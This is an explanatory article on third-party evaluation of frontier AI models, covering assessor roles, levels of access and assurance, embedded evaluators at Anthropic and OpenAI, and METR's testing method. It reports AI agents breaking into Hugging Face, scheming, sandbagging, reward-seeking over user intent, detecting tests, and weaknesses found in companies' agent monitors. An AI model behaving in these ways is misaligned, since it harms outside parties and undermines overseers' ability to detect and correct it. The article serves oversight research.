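# Independent evaluation of AI systems and public participation in assessing them

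## Who assesses AI systems and what their assessments are for

People assess an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out what it can do, how it behaves, and whether the company that built it keeps its promises. The developer normally makes the first assessment, testing a model before release and publishing some of the results in a document called a system card. Customers, insurers and governments then have to decide how much to trust those results, and many of them seek help from outsiders such as specialist testing groups, government institutes, university researchers, reporters and consulting firms. Members of the public also take part, sometimes as testers and sometimes on panels that consider which uses of AI people should accept.

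Much of the recent effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the category as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a system leaves it as better ones appear.

### First, second and third parties

The terms first-, second- and third-party assessment come from auditing in older industries. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product. A second-party assessor has a contract with the company, and a third-party assessor is independent of it. Writers on AI agree on the first term but less on the other two. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats any contracted tester as a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention in which the second party is typically a customer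 checking that a supplier has kept to its contract, and a company may itself engage the third party. Its example is Facebook, which engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a hired outsider is an "external" auditor, and only an unhired one, such as a journalist or a regulator, counts as a third party.

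The same consultancy can therefore count as a third party in one paper and a second party in another. Who directs the work matters most. In the sense that fits most current practice, a third-party evaluation is testing by a body that neither built the system nor works under its developer's direction. Who pays for the work can affect who directs it but doesn't determine it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain that freedom from direction means evaluators use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and access. They add the practical conditions that evaluators can run and repeat the tests, and can keep doing so over time.

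### Evaluations, assessments and audits

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues say that audits of frontier AI also require information that the company does not publish.

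A tester who gives a model 500 chemistry questions and counts the right answers is running an evaluation. An auditor might rerun that evaluation, and would then check whether the tested model was the one the company released, whether anyone left out a worse result, and whether staff did what company policy requires after a high score. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise describes an evaluation as a test run within an audit. It also distinguishes between audits of models, of governance (how a company makes and enforces its decisions), and of applications (a product in a particular use).

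In everyday use, "audit" has a looser meaning than this. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, found that audits "remain poorly defined", which makes a claim that a product has been audited hard to check. Even specialists use the word inconsistently. Raji and colleagues note that work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing, but a page later they call one such project an audit. It helps to ask what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

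### The outside assessors

Two specialist groups appear often in reports on frontier models. METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks take humans. It also investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, which makes it a vendor as well as a research group.

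Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its US counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI points out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that state bodies can draw on knowledge about weapons and hostile actors that private testers lack. Institutes from several countries also test together, although not on equal terms. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya's institute running a model itself.

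Academics and journalists often have no more access to an AI system than ordinary users do. Researchers have tested LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates for racial and gender bias, for example. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores that a program called COMPAS gave to criminal defendants in Florida with what those defendants later did. Commercial firms range from small specialists in attacking AI systems to large contractors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists two of the specialists, Gray Swan AI and Haize Labs, alongside METR and Apollo. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture.

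A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give their conclusions. Belgium convened one on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Panel members hear from people who run tests, but do not usually run tests themselves. They then say what they think a society should permit, require or refuse.

### What assessors examine

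The most familiar tests of AI systems measure capability. Evaluators ask a model questions with known answers, or give it tools and a task, such as breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They may also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search. Buyers use the results to judge whether a product works. Government institutes are more concerned with whether a model is dangerous, and UK AISI prioritises chemical, biological and cyber capabilities because a model that is good at these could help someone do large-scale harm.

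Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from using a capability harmfully, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Evaluators test them by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system fail. Evaluators need to keep these results separate from those of capability tests, because a model that refuses to explain a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Testers therefore sometimes break the safeguards to measure what the model can do without them.

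A model's propensities are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, for instance whether it deceives its user or works around a restriction. They are harder to measure than capabilities, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Company practice is the fourth object of assessment and the one outsiders have examined least. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, third-party work dealt mostly with capabilities and increasingly with propensities, but seldom with safety culture or how companies govern risk. They single out METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first real audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on procedures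 as on the model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, months before any customer sees it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm."

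Some people assess AI for problems other than catastrophe. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists seven: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

### Measurement and judgement: an invented example

Suppose a company sells pharmacies a chat assistant and claims that it "answers questions about everyday medicines accurately, sends urgent cases to a pharmacist, and is safe for the public."

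An evaluator can test much of that. She collects 1,000 realistic questions and asks experienced pharmacists to mark the urgent ones. They mark 100. The assistant sends 96 of these to a pharmacist, along with 45 of the 900 that were not urgent. On a stricter setting that the company also offers, it sends 99 of the urgent questions and 180 of the others. For every 1,000 questions, the stricter setting catches three more people in danger and makes 135 more wait for a pharmacist they did not need.

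Which setting is right, and whether either is "safe", depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a longer queue, and on what people would do without the assistant. Further testing cannot settle these questions. The answers may also depend on who the missed patients are. If most of them wrote in a second language, the evaluator can measure that, but not whether the difference is tolerable. The pharmacists had already made a judgement when they decided what to call urgent. Technical skill gives the evaluator no special authority over these choices, and patients, regulators or a citizen panel may have a better claim to make them.

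*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) builds on this division by recommending that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, and that the checking organisations apply those criteria without deciding for themselves which risks deserve regulation. It also recommends that a finding apply only to a defined version and use. The pharmacy result would be weak evidence about next year's model, or about the same model in a hospital. UK AISI is more cautious still and considers the science too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe, although independent tests can check particular claims and prompt improvements.

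### The case for and against company self-testing

A developer that tests its own AI systems has a conflict of interest, because it gains from an early release and employs the people who could delay one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products.

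Selective reporting is easier to document. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources published afterwards, most of them written entirely by third parties. Developers reported little on social impact, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. These findings cover only what companies publish. A company may well test for bias without publishing the result, but buyers then can't see it. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell a product or a rule requires them.

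Developers can also miss problems in their own systems while acting in good faith. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and no company employs people who know every setting in which others will use its product. There is some direct evidence that outsiders help. UK AISI and CAISI tested systems before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But outsiders miss things too. For years, the US government's own tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups.

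Parts of the companies' defence are right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, stresses in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Some facts, such as where training data came from, are available only from the developer. But internal teams may lack specialist knowledge, such as how someone would make a pathogen, and the Forum itself recommends outside help in specialised or classified fields.

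The companies have a strong point about confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model could assist an attack may be useful to attackers, and full replication of a test can expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that many details should stay private. They propose the approach used in financial auditing, where auditors see confidential records and publish only their conclusions. Under that arrangement, confidentiality is still a reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to keep outsiders away.

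UK AISI expects its quickest automated round to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough work to take several weeks of testing, while companies update their systems constantly. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers add to the time pressure by giving evaluators very little time. But once a product is public, thousands of outside researchers can respond to a new problem faster than one internal team.

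The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessment should complement internal testing. It says outsiders can confirm the company's work, test the same claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff the company lacks. The Forum acknowledges that outsiders in the last role do more to help the company test than to check a safety claim. A system card that names an outside firm therefore does not by itself show that the firm made an independent check.

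### From face recognition to frontier models

The modern history conventionally starts in 2018 with Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women. The US government's testers then examined demographic differences in face recognition and found, as Raji and colleagues recount, that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. These tests were of finished products, but with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI began to support independent evaluations of early versions of a model before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The British and American governments announced their institutes that November, and an early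 member of the American staff told Lawfare that testing before release was part of the mandate they built up. By GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI was arranging outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four assessors including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier.

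## What access outside evaluators get

Some outside evaluators test an AI system through an ordinary customer account. Others work in the developer's office on a company laptop and read the developer's internal records. The difference matters because some faults are almost impossible to find from a customer account, however skilled the tester is.

### Testing without permission

Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Researchers who work this way don't need an invitation and can publish without asking anyone, but they must accept the product's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, reverse-engineer the model or produce harmful material, and red teaming consists largely of doing those things. A company that sees one account repeatedly ask for a nerve agent can't easily tell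 whether the user is testing the model or intends harm, and may close the account in either case.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that the generator would produce near-copies of film stills. The company banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the episode in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

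Researchers also risk being sued by companies for breach of contract. In the United States, a company might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and researchers who study racial bias rather than security flaws can't be sure it covers them. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt such work from section 1201. The Office refused in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law.

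In March 2024 more than 300 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans. The accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, whose lead author was Shayne Longpre, proposed that companies commit to both protections for researchers who follow the rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue does little to help them keep testing if they lose their accounts. Since abusers could claim to be researchers, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or that companies at least give suspended researchers reasons and a proper appeal.

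The protections that followed are voluntary and uneven. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people to report security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt. That month Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors". They want to protect only people who follow established good practice and to ensure that nobody escapes liability for real damage.

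Even a fully protected researcher can test only what the company sells. The product's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may prevent her from repeating a test enough times to trust the result. She also can't start until after release, when people may already have been harmed. Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and inspect it thoroughly without asking permission.

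### Model access, information and time

Companies give some evaluators more access than customers get, and the terms vary from test to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

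With black-box access, evaluators send a model prompts and read its responses. The company may also give them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may let them switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or show them the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These extras help evaluators find out whether a model that failed at a dangerous task was incapable of it, refused it or deliberately underperformed. But nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get the strongest performance from a system. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Evaluators who don't know the trigger could run thousands of tests without seeing the behaviour.

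Grey-box access adds some internal signals. Log-probabilities are among the most useful, and show how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, she can add up the figures for that answer to calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear, although she has to think of the answer first. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. If a little extra training brings out a skill the model had seemed to lack, the skill was probably latent, and someone else who can fine-tune the model could bring it out too.

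White-box access opens a model's full internals to evaluators. They can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and use its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or disturb the activations to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. These methods offer the best chance of catching sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, but the evidence for them comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

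Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its test results. If the developer has used the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to tell it to avoid chemistry, failing chemistry questions is weak evidence that the model doesn't know chemistry. Developers sometimes disclose very little. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful to know but depends on OpenAI's word. With full transcripts of the internal tests, an evaluator could judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and see whether the company had reported only results with the safeguards switched on.

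Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. The model showed little deception in testing, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised the tests. To find out, evaluators need to design new tests and repeat old ones. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have time for neither. A longer evaluation delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer matches the one it ships.

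More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities let an evaluator who is short of time get a reliable result from fewer runs. But a large archive of documents is of little use to someone with five days to read it, and even the complete training data would not make a backdoor easy to find by prompting alone.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. They designed the levels to fit the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

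| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to switch off filters | AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | AL2, plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access |
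| Working days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Evaluators can find | Obvious weaknesses and a rough level of capability | Latent skills, some rare outputs and subtler gaps in safeguards | Hidden behaviour, sandbagging and misleading internal results |
| Evaluators may miss | Backdoors, and skills that prompting fails to draw out | Behaviour that only the model's internals reveal, and errors in internal reports | Anything the company leaves out of its records, and much of how staff behave in practice |

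Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a larger jump or when a release decision depends on the result. They describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer than 20 days, which is below the minimum for even the lowest level.

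Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and some parts of it have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, the scores those filters produced, and a list of known weaknesses. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days. All of this is based on public documents, so companies may have given some evaluators more than anyone has disclosed.

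The access-level labels are not yet reliable. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts both in AL2. A company could therefore claim AL2 under the second scheme for access that counts as AL1 under the first. A list of what the evaluators could do is more informative than the label.

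### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Deeper access helps an auditor reach a higher level, but she must also rely less on what the company tells her and examine more of the organisation.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for frontier AI in general and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. From AAL-3 upwards, auditors take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had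 deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor trying to rule out deception could not rely on documents the company selected. She would need her own means of confirming, for example, that the company had shown her every model it was running and that nobody had removed anything from the training records. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on such methods, and the leading developers to try them in early pilots.

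One of the best existing reviews still fell far short of that standard. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. But on many points the METR reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and their methods would not have worked against a company that set out to game the review.

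### Why evaluators wanted to come in earlier

Until recently, outsiders who tested a model before release usually received its final checkpoint, the saved copy the company was about to release. By January 2025, METR was arguing that testing before release did not manage risk adequately, because a company's own use of a model also carries dangers. For instance, a model with access to the company's computers might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor, and a test in the week before launch would come too late to prevent either.

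In September 2026 Apollo Research applied the argument to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the behaviour behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. An outside evaluator would have needed to see those earlier stages to have any chance of catching it, but that does not prove that one embedded at OpenAI would have done so. Apollo also had an interest in making this case, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

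Another reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a finished model behaves well only when it detects a test, a clean result means little, and the evaluator needs other evidence, such as records of what the model did in training or in ordinary work. Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can come to favour whatever the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Evaluators can measure the strength of this tendency from the last checkpoint alone, but they need earlier ones to track its growth and investigate when it began and what encouraged it.

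Outsiders had also found weaknesses in companies' internal procedures when given access to them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, also found new weaknesses. Customers don't use these monitoring systems, so nobody could have tested them through a public product.

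### The embedded teams of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the broadest promise in a September 2026 essay, committing the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

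Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged a few days later that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see. This left the company free to work out the details itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give METR access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

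Six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they can use internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its conclusions, subject to redactions in agreed categories.

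On paper, this comes close to what Amodei promised. METR's people can follow a problem from one team or document to another without first describing it in a formal request, which matters because outsiders often do not know which document to ask for. It is harder to judge from outside how freely staff talk to METR in practice, or whether six people can keep up with a company that is constantly training and changing models.

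In September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described the work of its four assessors. Each would receive what its assessment needed, including "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz).

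| Team at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, related training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flag; researchers who can explain them | Six people for four months, with access only to what the agreed questions need |
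| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, including failures its own monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
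| Goodfire | Problems in training that show up in a model's internals | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These teams will see much that a black-box tester could not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work that covers training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, the stages that a test of the final checkpoint leaves out. METR can choose its own priorities and searches within the training run. Goodfire's work, if it goes as planned, will give outside specialists access to the internals of a closed frontier model, which Charnock and colleagues had not seen anyone do at the start of the year. But Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, so it is better understood as help for the developer than as a third-party evaluation.

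Transluce's access is still narrower than an employee's, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the two as "not comparable". Its staff start in early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but only a selection of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If the selection leaves out the weakest tests, Transluce may never learn of them. Its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused is a partial remedy. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

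NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed and think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. The comparison with Altman's pledge supports their view. METR's first assessment is confined to one training run, whereas an employee who came across something alarming in a different run could look into it or ask a colleague. OpenAI can fairly answer that this is a pilot, and that a team with a clear question may learn more in four months than one told to look at everything. But a limited scope is better suited to risks that somebody has already thought of than to unforeseen ones.

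Gyges' objection applies even to Anthropic's more generous terms. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, and argues that METR's team is too small for the job. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic had announced the details, but under the announced terms METR's access still depends on Anthropic's permission.

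### Security, workload and the proposed remedies

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, in a project that Google supported. They identified seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Some of these risks come from the same tools that improve evaluations. Someone with log-probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture. A helpful-only model would also assist criminals, and attackers could use a tester's notes on how she broke the safeguards.

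Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues raise the further risk that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR now has people working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

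Most of the proposed remedies are meant to let evaluators use sensitive material without taking it away. Under "structured access", the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators run approved operations through a controlled interface. They can fine-tune it or examine its activations without holding a copy of the weights. For documents, the company can provide a reading room on its premises, with accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file. Other industries have long used such measures, along with background checks and non-disclosure agreements, for confidential inspections. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive records to only a few members of the audit team, or let an AI system summarise material too secret to share; the auditor would then need some reason to trust the summariser.

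Newer cryptographic and hardware methods could reduce how much evaluators and developers need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without disclosing the data. Neither is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools must handle very large computations more efficiently.

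Another objection is that outside evaluation adds to the company's workload. Somebody has to set up accounts, clear documents and answer questions, often just before a launch, and the people who know how to do this safely may be the busiest. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate each test from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. A team that stays for months might also take less effort per finding than a series of newcomers, though nobody has yet measured this.

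Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of wider access may well outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies already invite outsiders when no law requires it. That is a fair argument for the access companies have chosen to give, but a weaker one for the deeper access they have so far declined, which also carries greater security risks. The case for AL2 is stronger because companies have already provided several of its elements and existing safeguards cover most of the remaining risk.

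### Access and evidence

An evaluator with excellent access can still produce weak evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about METR's place at Anthropic, saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

Even with a lot of access, outside evaluators can struggle to interpret the evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same high-access exercise, says that much of the evidence METR can't show readers had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to put it together and had no agreed method for interpreting it.

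Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. The records stay inside the company, and developers often replace their models, so a second team may not have access to the version that was tested. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies keep tested versions available to evaluators after replacing them.

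## How a test is run, scored and checked for error

Evaluators used to test most models by asking questions and marking the answers. Many now test agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, sometimes for hours. An agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, how much computing the testers pay for, and whether anyone reads the record of what the agent did. METR tests how long a task an agent can complete, and it has published the steps, so its test is a useful one to follow from start to finish.

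### From claim to report

Testers first need a claim that a result could support or contradict. "This model is good at programming" is too vague. METR instead estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR needs tasks of known length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a collection drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes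 one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. When nobody produced a usable time for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks.

The testers then choose a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and controls when it may retry. METR tries harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It keeps these practice tasks separate from the test tasks. UK AISI does the same, because a harness tuned on the test tasks would make the model look better than it is. The testers also set a budget, which limits the model's time and the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it can read and write.

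METR runs the agent six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. Open-ended answers need judgement. UK AISI often has a language model grade them against a marking scheme written by experts, after calibrating the model against human graders. Automatic graders make mistakes, which is one reason UK AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

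METR checks the computer's scores before accepting them. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

The report should let readers reconstruct how the test was run, scored and checked. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state their claim, describe the tasks, identify the exact system and its safeguards, and give the harness and budget. They should also explain how they looked for errors and how any they confirmed changed the score. Most of the list is ordinary good practice, though it comes from a company describing how others should test its products. One request serves OpenAI more directly. It wants evaluators of its models to run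 at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding software, since users are likely to use the models that way.

A model's name alone doesn't identify the system tested, because checkpoints with the same name can perform differently. UK AISI tested a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. It completed one called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

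### Capability ceilings, comparisons and safeguard tests

An evaluator might want to know the most a model can do, which of two models is better, or whether a model's safeguards will hold. OpenAI's playbook matches each question with a different test set-up.

| Question | Set-up | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most this system can do? | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Treating failure in a weak harness as inability |
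| Which system does better? | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | Improving the set-up for only one system |
| Will the safeguards withstand an attack? | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of adversary, with a stated budget | Trying only simple prompts, or giving a weak attacker unrealistic resources |

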